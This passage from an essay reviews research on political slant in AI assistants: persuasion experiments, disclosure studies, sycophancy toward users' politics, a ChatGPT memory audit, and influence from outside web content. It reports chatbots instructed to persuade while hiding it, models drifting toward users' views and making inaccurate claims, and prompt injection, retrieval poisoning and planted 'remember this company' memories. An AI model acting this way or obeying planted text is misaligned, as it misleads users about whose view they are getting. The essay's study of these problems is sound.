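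The size of the shift depended considerably on the prompt's wording. Telling the assistant "Be as persuasive as you can" produced a shift of 8.3 points, and telling it to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6. Framing the argument around the listener's moral values worked worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. So a deployer who wants to persuade people doesn't need data about them or any skill in rhetoric.

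Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Across all conversations, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, according to a checking model whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by about 16 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed. In those conditions, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

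The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce twenty-odd factual claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. A charity that tells its assistant to argue from evidence could therefore misinform its visitors without meaning to.

A deployer doesn't need a leading model either. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model write at least twelve replies at each turn, and sent the one that a second model predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size, and its developer then has little say over the prompt.

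Changing people's choice of candidate is harder. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Three rounds of messages moved support by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of that shift remained a month later. According to Science in Poland, in conversations about policy the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved potential Harris voters by 2.3.

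Those shifts are small, but Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. Scientific American reports larger effects among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved people by ten points or more, presumably because fewer had made up their minds. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, yet those supporting right-leaning candidates made noticeably more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning candidates.

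An assistant with a hidden slant can influence people even when they come to it for information or feedback. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a GPT-3.5 assistant secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants played a mayor dividing money among four services and discussed their plans with the assistant. On average, Democrats with the conservative assistant cut education's share of the money by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal assistant raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The slanted assistants used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as security or fairness.

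Participants also used the assistants to learn about obscure policies, and most began by asking what the policy was. The conservative assistant moved members of both parties away from policies that liberals tend to support. The liberal assistant moved people no further towards these policies than the neutral one did, because the neutral one also moved people to the left. Fisher and colleagues measured only the immediate effect.

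In ordinary use, the effects may be much smaller. A visitor can close the page after one reply, and she also hears from friends, newspapers and the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main practical limit is whether people are willing to have long political discussions with an AI. This probably limits a campaign, which has to start the conversation, more than an advice page, whose visitors arrive with a question. Even without a conversation, reading a single 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people by roughly seven points in the same experiments, judging by how much more persuasive the conversations were. But participants gave their opinions straight afterwards, before anyone could argue with them.

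### Is telling people enough?

Disclosure is the usual defence of a deployer who sets a stance. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The deployer tells the user that it has set a stance.
2. The user understands what this means for the answers.
3. She can therefore discount the slant.
4. If she doesn't like it, she can leave.

If all of this holds, anyone who keeps using the assistant has accepted its stance, and the deployer has not wronged them. The argument can still work when some of these conditions fail. An employee who has to use the company's assistant loses little if she can discount what she reads, and a shopper who is bad at discounting can still go elsewhere. The argument is weakest when people can neither discount what they read nor go elsewhere.

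The effect of disclosure depends on what the deployer discloses. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot built on GPT-5.6 Terra in July 2026. The chatbot argued for one side and had instructions to use facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Some participants saw no notice, some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and some saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one about concealment. The chatbot moved participants' views by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with both.

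The label probably failed because participants already knew what it said. At least 98% of the participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. On this evidence, such a notice does very little to counter a slant.

The researchers also told everyone that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and people who weren't shown the assistant's instructions still moved by more than twelve points. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. So a party's assistant can be open about its owner and still persuade many people. Seeing the instructions made people warier, but the instructions included an order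 to hide the goal, which would put most people off, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from that line. A charity whose prompt just says to favour rent caps might lose less influence by showing it to visitors.

Publishing a prompt on the web, as xAI does, is a weaker disclosure than showing it to users as they start to type. Researchers and journalists can check it, but few users are likely to look it up. Some advice to deployers has encouraged secrecy instead. Neumann and colleagues quote a prompt that Microsoft's Azure service suggested to deployers, in which the assistant declines to discuss its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". Users can't count on the assistant to volunteer a stance either. Pradhan and colleagues found that models covertly nudge users towards the models' own positions, and argue that models should disclose when they do this.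 A deployer might also misstate its purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Even people who see a notice may not connect it with the advice they are getting. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They randomly selected a fifth of the books to promote, so people choosing blindly would have picked a promoted one about 20% of the time. The detection score below is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

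| What people used | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, promoted books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the label on the book without applying it to what the chatbot wrote about the book. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) likewise notes that users can miss sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's replies even when the company discloses them.

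Because the researchers chose the promoted books at random, those books were no better than the rest on average. Shoppers who fully discounted the promotion would have chosen promoted books about as often as shoppers using the ordinary search, but the actual shoppers chose them far more often. The political experiments have no such baseline. Someone who still changes her mind after reading a chatbot's instructions may have heard a good argument, so the 6.3 points that remained in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment aren't necessarily a failure of disclosure. The shoppers also didn't seem very upset. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by only about five percentage points.

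People who notice that an assistant is slanted may still be influenced by it. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of the people with a slanted assistant recognised the bias, and they seemed to shift about as much as those who didn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the groups were small and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice the bias. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a sycophantic assistant and saw either no banner or one of three. The banners that warned of sycophancy made people consider the assistant less objective but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

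Quoting instructions may have worked better in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment because people could see exactly what to distrust. Someone who reads that an assistant tends to agree with its users still has to work out which sentences to ignore. This is only a guess, because the subjects were also very different.

A user who suspects a bias can also change her question. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a thirty-token request for a comparison to the user's message removed the push towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, though it did not help where the sponsored product was harmful. That is encouraging, but a user has to suspect something before she will try this, and most of Salvi and colleagues' shoppers did not suspect anything.

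Shops and campaigns have different incentives to be open about persuasion. In the book experiment, an instruction to hide the persuasion cut the share choosing promoted books from 61% to 41%, while honest labels reduced it far less, so a shop has little to gain from hiding it. A campaign that shows people its instructions may lose half its effect. Disclosure may also turn people against the campaign, since participants who read the instructions supported stronger penalties for it. Few campaigns will disclose their instructions unless someone requires them to.

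These experiments reveal little about whether disclosure would drive users away. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. After that, people who had read the instructions stayed slightly longer than those who had seen no notice, perhaps to argue back, but someone who came across the same chatbot on a website might never have started a conversation.

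Some users can't switch to another assistant even if they are told about the stance. An employee has no other help desk for her company's rules on leave, and a pupil can't choose a different tutor. Disclosure helps them only if they discount what the assistant says, which adults in these experiments did only in part and children would presumably do worse. It makes more sense to show the instructions to someone who can get them changed, such as the pupils' parents or a staff representative. An employer that wouldn't want its staff to hear what the prompt says has a good reason to remove the stance.

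## Users: stances requested and stances inferred

The landlord in the rent example can change the assistant's answer in three ways. She can ask for the case against rent caps. She can argue against them herself, perhaps by citing a city where the supply of rental flats fell after caps came in. Or she can mention that she lets out a flat, and the assistant may guess what she would like to hear and answer accordingly.

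Most people regard requesting a stance as ordinary use of the tool. The landlord who asks for a speech on one side knows what she requested, so she is unlikely to mistake it for a balanced judgement, and she can ask for the other side too. If she instead asks what the city should do, and the assistant adjusts its answer to her remark about the flat, she has no sign that a tenant would have got a different answer. This adjustment is sycophancy, a term few researchers would apply to a speech the user requested.

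OpenAI makes much the same distinction. It writes that defaults such as objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that requiring an explicit instruction keeps a change of stance visible to the user.

### When an argument should change the answer

A good argument ought to change an answer, so a change of stance after an argument can be sound reasoning or plain giving in. For factual claims, probability theory offers a rough guide. Let H be the claim that rent caps reduce the supply of rented flats, and let A be the event that the user presents a particular argument for H. Bayes' rule gives:

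odds of H after A = odds of H before A × P(A | H) / P(A | not H)

The fraction compares how likely the user would be to offer this argument if the claim were true with how likely she would be if it were false. For a familiar argument, it is close to 1. Landlords have argued for decades that rent caps drive owners out of the market, and they would probably argue this whether or not it was true. The argument also appears many times in the model's training data. A figure from last month's housing survey is different, because the landlord could hardly have cited it honestly if the survey had found the opposite. The assistant should revise its view in response to the survey figure, but barely revise it in response to the familiar argument. Value questions have no such formula, but an argument can still raise a consideration that the first answer left out.

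An experimenter can check for this by giving a model an argument for a claim in one conversation and an argument against it in another. A model that already knew both arguments should stay roughly where it was. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, ran this test on four models with the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. GPT-4 wrote one supporting and one opposing argument for each proposition. The models answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), ten times in each condition. These are the average scores when the argument came in the same message as the question:

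| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 |

Command R and Mistral shifted towards whichever argument they were given. DeepSeek-R1 shifted only when the argument opposed the proposition. Llama shifted towards agreement even when given an opposing argument, which looks more like confusion than persuasion. It did shift towards disagreement when the opposing argument came in a second message, after it had answered.

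"Suggestible" seems a better word for this than Kaur's "sycophantic", because the prompt attributed the arguments to nobody, so there was no user to please. The models' answers stayed the same on some propositions, such as that governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, and changed on others, such as that punishment matters more than rehabilitation. It may be reasonable to hold a view on criminal justice less firmly than a view on fraud. But if one paragraph from either side can change the answer, the user who supplies that paragraph is choosing the model's stance.

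The quality of an argument should matter too. Kaur repeated the test with arguments that people had rated for quality, and reports that an argument's strength influenced how often the models shifted toward its position. This is some evidence that the models respond to an argument's content, not just its presence.

A user's persistence alone should not change an assistant's stance. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a finding by Nogueira and colleagues that sustained argument over several turns produces two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. A long argument adds reasons as well as pressure, so this figure doesn't separate their effects. Timoneda's own experiment came closer to isolating pressure. Scripted users pressed six models twice for a direct answer without saying which answer they wanted. On climate change, the answers moved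 slightly towards the scientific consensus with each press, even when the user was a sceptic. Pressing a model for a direct answer evidently has a different effect from pressing it for a particular one.

### Wording and stated politics

Users also reveal their politics through the words they choose. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, built a set of test questions called POLI-SHIFT to measure how models respond to such signals. They tested ten models on ten topics, including immigration, abortion and the war in Gaza, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They started from questions in national election surveys and varied them in three ways:

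- They swapped a contested term, for example "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants".
- They built in an assumption, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow.
- They left the question alone and added a short biography of the user, drawn from 2,700 combinations of political ideology, race, gender, age and education.

The table shows the gap between answers to opposing versions, in points on a five-point scale. Each range runs from the least to the most responsive model. "Open" models have weights that anyone can download.

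| What varied | Open models, multiple choice | Open models, free text | Closed models, multiple choice | Closed models, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested term | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.27 to 0.92 | 0.16 to 1.01 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Built-in assumption | 0.37 to 1.26 | 1.02 to 2.21 | 0.34 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 1.79 |
| Liberal or conservative user | 0.83 to 1.48 | Not tested | 0.61 to 0.68 | Not tested |

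Swapping a term reversed the side the model favoured in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. The closed models differed widely in the multiple-choice format. GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did so in less than 1%.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call these shifts "ideological mimicry", which fits the biographies better than the assumptions. If someone asks what to do about the strain on public services, a good answer will discuss that strain. Contested terms fall between biographies and assumptions, since "illegal" and "undocumented" don't mean quite the same thing. The multiple-choice version has the further problem that its scoring records a gap when a model agrees both that immigration strains services and that it helps growth, even though those views don't contradict each other.

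The biographies give the clearest result because the question stayed the same. Every model with enough usable answers moved towards the user's stated ideology. In the open models, ideology accounted for 12% to 37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and no other trait, including race, gender, age and education, accounted for more than 2%. But a biography containing the word "conservative" just before a multiple-choice question is a much stronger signal than most people give, and the study didn't test long conversations or memory.

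A political label, unlike a stated opinion, moves an answer only if the model guesses what people with that label think, and the guess can be wrong about the individual. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two signals separately. The study showed 13 models invented news items with evidence for both sides of 450 policy dilemmas. In some conditions the user argued for one side without revealing a political identity. In others the model received a description of the user's political type, with or without an opinion. Models that were easily swayed by opinions were not necessarily swayed by labels, and the two together usually moved an answer less than the sum of their separate effects.

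Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own. The persona changed the models' initial positions but had limited effect on how far users then moved them. If that holds for ordinary instructions, the charity's prompt would make its assistant favour rent caps on average without stopping it from shifting towards each visitor's views. The label results may be somewhat high, however, because the prompt told the model that it was writing an analysis for this particular user, which is close to asking it to tailor the analysis.

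### Who gets an answer

An assistant can also treat users differently by answering some and evading others. Timoneda tested for this with 7,500 scripted conversations across six models. Over seven messages of small talk, the user revealed a position on a topic, which ranged across conversations from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. The user then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a straight reply. Two judge models scored each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if the model set out both sides without giving a view.

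| Model | Refusals on abortion | Average stance when it took one: lowest and highest, by user's position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Few answers, mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. It wasn't simply agreeing with the conservative users, since some of those positions leaned towards their views and some against. An average score would have hidden how much more often Claude took a position with them, and made it look neutral to everybody.

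The stance figures for the models that mostly refused are based on few answers. Timoneda checked the worst case by counting every refusal as the answer that would most weaken the pattern, and on abortion the pattern held only for GPT-5.5. A model that refused the direct question had also not necessarily been neutral earlier in the conversation. By the user's fourth statement about abortion, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals. When then asked the question directly, it declined to take a position about three times in four.

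On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral almost always gave sceptics the scientific consensus. Gemma took a position with sceptics only about half the time. Grok's answers averaged 9.64 out of 10 when it had no information about the user and 6.78 when the user was strongly sceptical. The average also fell, to 8.35, with strong believers in the science, so part of the drop seems to come from having a conversation at all rather than from the user's views. All six models condemned Nazism when the user sympathised with it, but agreed with users about pineapple on pizza.

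Timoneda infers that models show restraint on politics because of a policy, not because they lack the ability to take a stance. The evidence that they have the ability is stronger than the evidence for a policy. A model might keep its stance against Nazism because its developer trained it to, or because nearly all the text about Nazism in its pretraining data condemns it.

These users stated an opinion on abortion before asking about it, so the main results concern stated opinions more than guesses about identity. At the end of the abortion conversations, the user changed the subject to gun control, which was a better test of guessing. Only Grok's answers on guns followed the user's view on abortion. All six models could place users correctly on a left-right scale when asked, so a model can work out someone's politics without letting them affect its answer.

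### How training rewards agreement

Preference training can produce sycophancy even if nobody wants it. The developer uses the comparisons of answers to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. A common version gives each answer a reward r and assumes that:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose two answers about rent caps are equally good except that A agrees with the user and B doesn't, and raters choose A 55% of the time. The reward gap, r_A − r_B, is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The developer then trains the assistant to earn high rewards without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. At the theoretical optimum, this multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where a smaller β allows more change. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so an assistant that used to give the two answers equally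 often would now give A 88% of the time. Real training doesn't follow the formula this neatly, but the example shows how raters' slight preference for answers that agree with the user can become a strong tendency in the model.

Pretraining may also contribute. People who write "undocumented migrants" tend to argue for one side, so a model that has learned to continue their text may favor that side even if it was never trained to please users. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not identify the cause of the shifts they measured. Researchers would have to run the same test on one model at successive stages of its training to find the cause.

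The best-known failure of preference training began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the other tests looked good, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

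OpenAI's written rules were already against this behaviour. Earlier that year, The Decoder had reported that the *Model Spec* called for models to act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". The main change since then has been in testing. By March 2026, OpenAI listed sycophancy among the behaviours it evaluates separately, and Guo and Wolfe had published a broader set of tests for compliance with the Spec.

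Political agreement is harder to detect than flattery. A tester can recognise gushing praise in a single reply, but each of GPT-5.5's answers on abortion would look reasonable on its own. To see how the answers differ, someone has to compare conversations with different users, which no ordinary user can do.

### ChatGPT's memory before the midterms

Most of this evidence comes from invented users. The Center for Information Technology Policy at Princeton instead recruited 160 people who already used ChatGPT, in five states with competitive Senate races: Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections, a browser extension sent questions through each person's account about the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. Participants told the researchers about their politics, but the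 researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT, which could draw only on what it had picked up from earlier conversations.

The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

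The repeats matter because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Suppose an answer scores −1 with memory off and 0 with memory on. Memory may have caused the difference, or a second answer with memory off might have scored 0 as well. The researchers therefore calculated:

memory effect = average gap between answers with memory on and off − average gap between two answers in the same setting

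If memory had no effect, the two averages would be about equal. They differed by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This shows only that memory changed the slant by more than chance would, though the Center describes it as personalised answers containing more partisan slant. An answer can also change by becoming more balanced. In one of the Center's examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer that leaned Democratic (−1.5) without memory and a neutral one (0) with it.

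In a separate comparison, turning memory on moved answers towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a very small shift of a little under a tenth of a point. This could mean that every answer moved imperceptibly or that about one in twelve moved by a whole point, which users would experience quite differently. The shift was large in the Center's other example, where a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with memory on.

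Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. Both came with memory on, but this is weak evidence that memory makes them more likely, since chance alone would produce that result one time in four. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, as the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy.

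The analysis is preliminary, and the Center warns that the numbers may change. The sample is also small for an effect of this size. But the study may understate personalisation overall, because the comparison leaves out any influence from details ChatGPT can see even with memory off, such as the user's name.

The audit found far smaller shifts than POLI-SHIFT did. This is unsurprising, because real memories contain occasional political remarks among recipes and work emails, and ChatGPT was writing full answers instead of choosing from five options.

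This drift is small, but it is the kind that OpenAI's explicit-instruction rule is meant to prevent. Timoneda points out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules specify how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. OpenAI's rule arguably covers the case anyway, but saying so explicitly would at least give testers something definite to check.

### Should the answer fit the user?

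Sometimes a good answer must depend on the user's values. In one question from the Princeton audit, a Texas voter says the cost of living is her main concern and asks whom to support for the Senate. An assistant that ignored this would have to rank the issues by somebody else's priorities, and it isn't obvious whose. If she had explained her priorities a month earlier, making her repeat them would add little. Respect for people's right to run their own lives seems to favour using what they have said matters to them.

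But people also ask questions to find out whether they are wrong. If landlords mostly read about flats leaving the market and tenants mostly read about evictions, both groups may come away surer of what they already thought. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues raise this worry, but they did not measure any effect on readers and note that they made no comparison with other media. Plenty of people already pick newspapers that agree with them, but they know which paper they bought, while an assistant's users may not know that its answer was fitted to them.

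Wrong guesses about a user's values can also be hard to correct. An assistant might silently assume that a landlord opposes rent caps, when she supports them because her mother rents. She doesn't know about the assumption, so she can't object to it as she would if she asked for one side of the argument and got the other.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the assistant uses a person's values to reach a verdict she has asked for, but not to choose which facts and arguments she sees. The landlord's flat is a good reason to explain what a rent cap would do to her income, but not to leave out what it would do for her tenants. The assistant could also mention what it is relying on, for example by writing "since you let out a flat", so that she can tell it to answer without that detail. This would make some replies clumsier, and it goes against OpenAI's newer guidance that models should work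 in such details silently or naturally where they can.

On this view, the most troubling result of the Princeton audit is that memory changed the slant of answers most on questions about the news, such as what had happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron. A voter's values can properly affect whom she should vote for but have no bearing on what happened at a rally.

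## Authors of outside content: informing the assistant or instructing it

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules allow an outside author to inform an assistant but not to command it. An instruction on the property lobby's page for AI systems to say that caps fail therefore has no authority.

This rule limits outside authors' influence less than it seems to, because an assistant searches the web for evidence, and evidence ought to change its answers. The lobby could delete the sentence, publish a careful account of landlords who sold their properties after a rent cap took effect, and fully comply with the rule. The second version may well change the answer more than the first, since developers train models to ignore commands from strangers but use the facts they supply.

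Users and deployers can also give outside text some of their authority. A programmer who asks for a new feature normally wants the assistant to follow the notes that came with the project's code. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant to adapt its style to a customer's saved preferences, which include a thank-you in every reply and free shipping on demand. The assistant should add the thank-you and refuse the free shipping.

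It can be hard to tell a claim from a command. OpenAI describes a spam filter that receives an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, followed by a note telling language models that the comment is "extremely relevant and definitely not spam". The note is worded as a false statement, but OpenAI classifies it as a malicious instruction. Similarly, a lobby that writes "No fair summary can leave out the fall in supply" is making a claim about fairness, but an assistant that accepts the claim will mention the fall in supply, as the lobby wants.

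### Four pages about rent

Suppose a tenant posts a review of a letting agent who raised her rent by a fifth as soon as a cap expired. She wrote it for other tenants, and an assistant that takes it into account uses it as she intended. If a campaign group had paid for forty such reviews, they wouldn't contain instructions either, but the assistant would mistake one group's view for the views of forty tenants.

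The landlord lobby's press release is openly one-sided, and a person who reads it sees the letterhead and discounts its claims accordingly. If the assistant writes "landlords are leaving the market" and drops "according to the landlords' association", it hides the source that the lobby honestly disclosed, and the user no longer knows to discount the claim.

Now suppose the lobby puts the same text on a website that looks like a local newspaper. The article contains no instructions, so a rule about instructions doesn't cover it. It may also contain no false statements about housing, but it misrepresents who wrote it, so neither the assistant nor the landlord can discount it properly.

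Of the four, only the hidden instruction clearly breaks the rule. It is also the easiest for a developer to train against, because it has a recognisable form. The planted article is probably the more serious threat to an assistant's viewpoint. It is wrong because its author uses a false identity, which is a separate problem from who may give orders.

### How far a few documents move an answer

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured the effect of true but one-sided documents. They took 210 contested questions on 42 topics and added documents to a store from which a model retrieves its evidence. The added documents all supported the proposition in question in one version and all opposed it in the other. Two people checked a sample of 252 documents, and after review all 252 proved to have verifiable, sourced claims.

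The model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the five documents that the search ranked highest and answered in a few sentences. A judge model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The table gives the averages, leaving out refusals:

| Documents added per topic | Average share of the topic's documents | Score when all added documents support | Score when all added documents oppose |
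|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

With seven added documents, the two versions differ by about 0.70, the same gap as if 35 of every 100 answers switched from opposing the proposition to supporting it. Four other models moved in the same directions, though Gemma 4 31B barely moved when the added documents opposed the proposition (−0.095).

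These figures probably exaggerate what happens in a commercial assistant. Yang and colleagues told the model to use only the retrieved documents and not to refuse for lack of evidence, so it could not use what it had learned in training. They also put the documents in the store themselves, while a real lobby has to get its page found. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) similarly assumes that each relevant search returns at least one of the attacker's pages, though it does not let the attacker control sites such as Wikipedia. Such experiments show how an assistant reads a page but provide little evidence of how often it would come across one.

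Material weaker than a sourced document can also shift a model's verdict. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, asked three models from 2025 whether voters should recall 32 Taiwanese officials, 31 of them legislators. Every model read Wikipedia pages and 7,108 posts from the officials' Facebook pages. In some runs, each model also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of recall. On a scale from −1 (against recall) to +1 (for it), the comments moved the average verdict from −0.18 to −0.01. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched from opposing recall (−0.11) to favouring it (+0.16).

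A mirrored set of comments against recall moved the verdict by only −0.07, which could be chance. Whether the comments manipulated the models or informed them is also debatable. Officials had written much of the other evidence, so a few comments from angry constituents arguably corrected a slant. An assistant that reads ten comments can't tell whether they represent ten thousand voters or one group of campaigners.

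Choosing ten comments with a more extreme tone roughly doubled the shift, but showing the models 50 or 100 comments did not increase it. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that more documents had more effect. Their result probably differed because only five places were available, and a larger number of documents filled more of them. Once a text is in front of the model, repeating the same message may add little.

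Only 4.9% of the models' stated reasons restated a claim from the comments, but the answers that didn't restate one still moved by 0.147, and their tone became more negative. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments worked through tone rather than argument, which would make the influence hard to defend as information. However, a model's stated reasons are imperfect evidence of what drove its answer, and a comment can draw attention to a fault already in the official record.

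Comments can also influence models that never read them. When the first model passed its verdict and reasons to a second, and the second to a third, the third still showed a shift of 0.078, although only the first had seen the comments. Most of this influence came through the written reasons. When the first model forwarded only its verdict and confidence, the average shift further down the chain fell from 0.097 to 0.021. As more products use teams of agents, an author may affect an answer from an assistant that never opened the author's page.

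### Writing for the assistant

Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search engines. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *GEO*, named the equivalent for AI answers "generative engine optimisation". They rewrote web pages in nine ways and measured how much of a model's answer then drew on each page and how early the page appeared in the answer. Adding quotations, statistics and citations raised a page's visibility by up to about 40%, while stuffing it with keywords, an old search-engine trick, did little. The gains were largest for pages that had ranked low.

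Those results come from models that are now several generations old, and they measure a page's visibility rather than its effect on the assistant's viewpoint. An assistant can quote a page at length and disagree with it. Still, the results suggest why a lobby with a research department might do well. Statistics and citations make a page more useful to a careful reader, so it is sensible to reward them, but an organisation can add figures that favour its side without making the page any fairer.

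Authors have more reason to write this way when readers stop visiting pages. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) puts the share of searches that end without a click at 60%. The Christian conservative voter guide that turned up in 39% of Grok's midterm recommendations was presumably written for churchgoers, but it may be an example of a text that happened to suit an AI assistant. A guide that names a preferred candidate in race after race almost directly answers the question of whom to vote for, whereas a newspaper profile needs interpreting.

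*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) examines which publishers' content can dominate AI answers about political parties. For elections, this is a better question than whether any one page is malicious. If a handful of sites supply most of what an assistant cites about a small party, the people who run those sites have considerable power over how voters see that party, even if they have never thought about AI.

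### Planted memories

Some companies try to influence what an assistant remembers. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, which its researchers found in 60 days of email traffic. Links and buttons for summarising a page also carried an instruction for the reader's assistant to remember the company, typically as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including some that sold health or financial services and one security firm.

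The report is good evidence that companies are trying this but weak evidence that it works. Microsoft gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. However, the researchers looked only at links in email, and anyone who can install a plug-in can now use the technique through ready-made website tools.

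Planted memories expose a weakness in the rule about outside text. A reader who clicks has agreed only to a summary, but the click also sends the company's request to the assistant as if the reader had made it. Under OpenAI's ranking, text with no authority then gains the authority of a user, and the assistant has no simple way to detect this.

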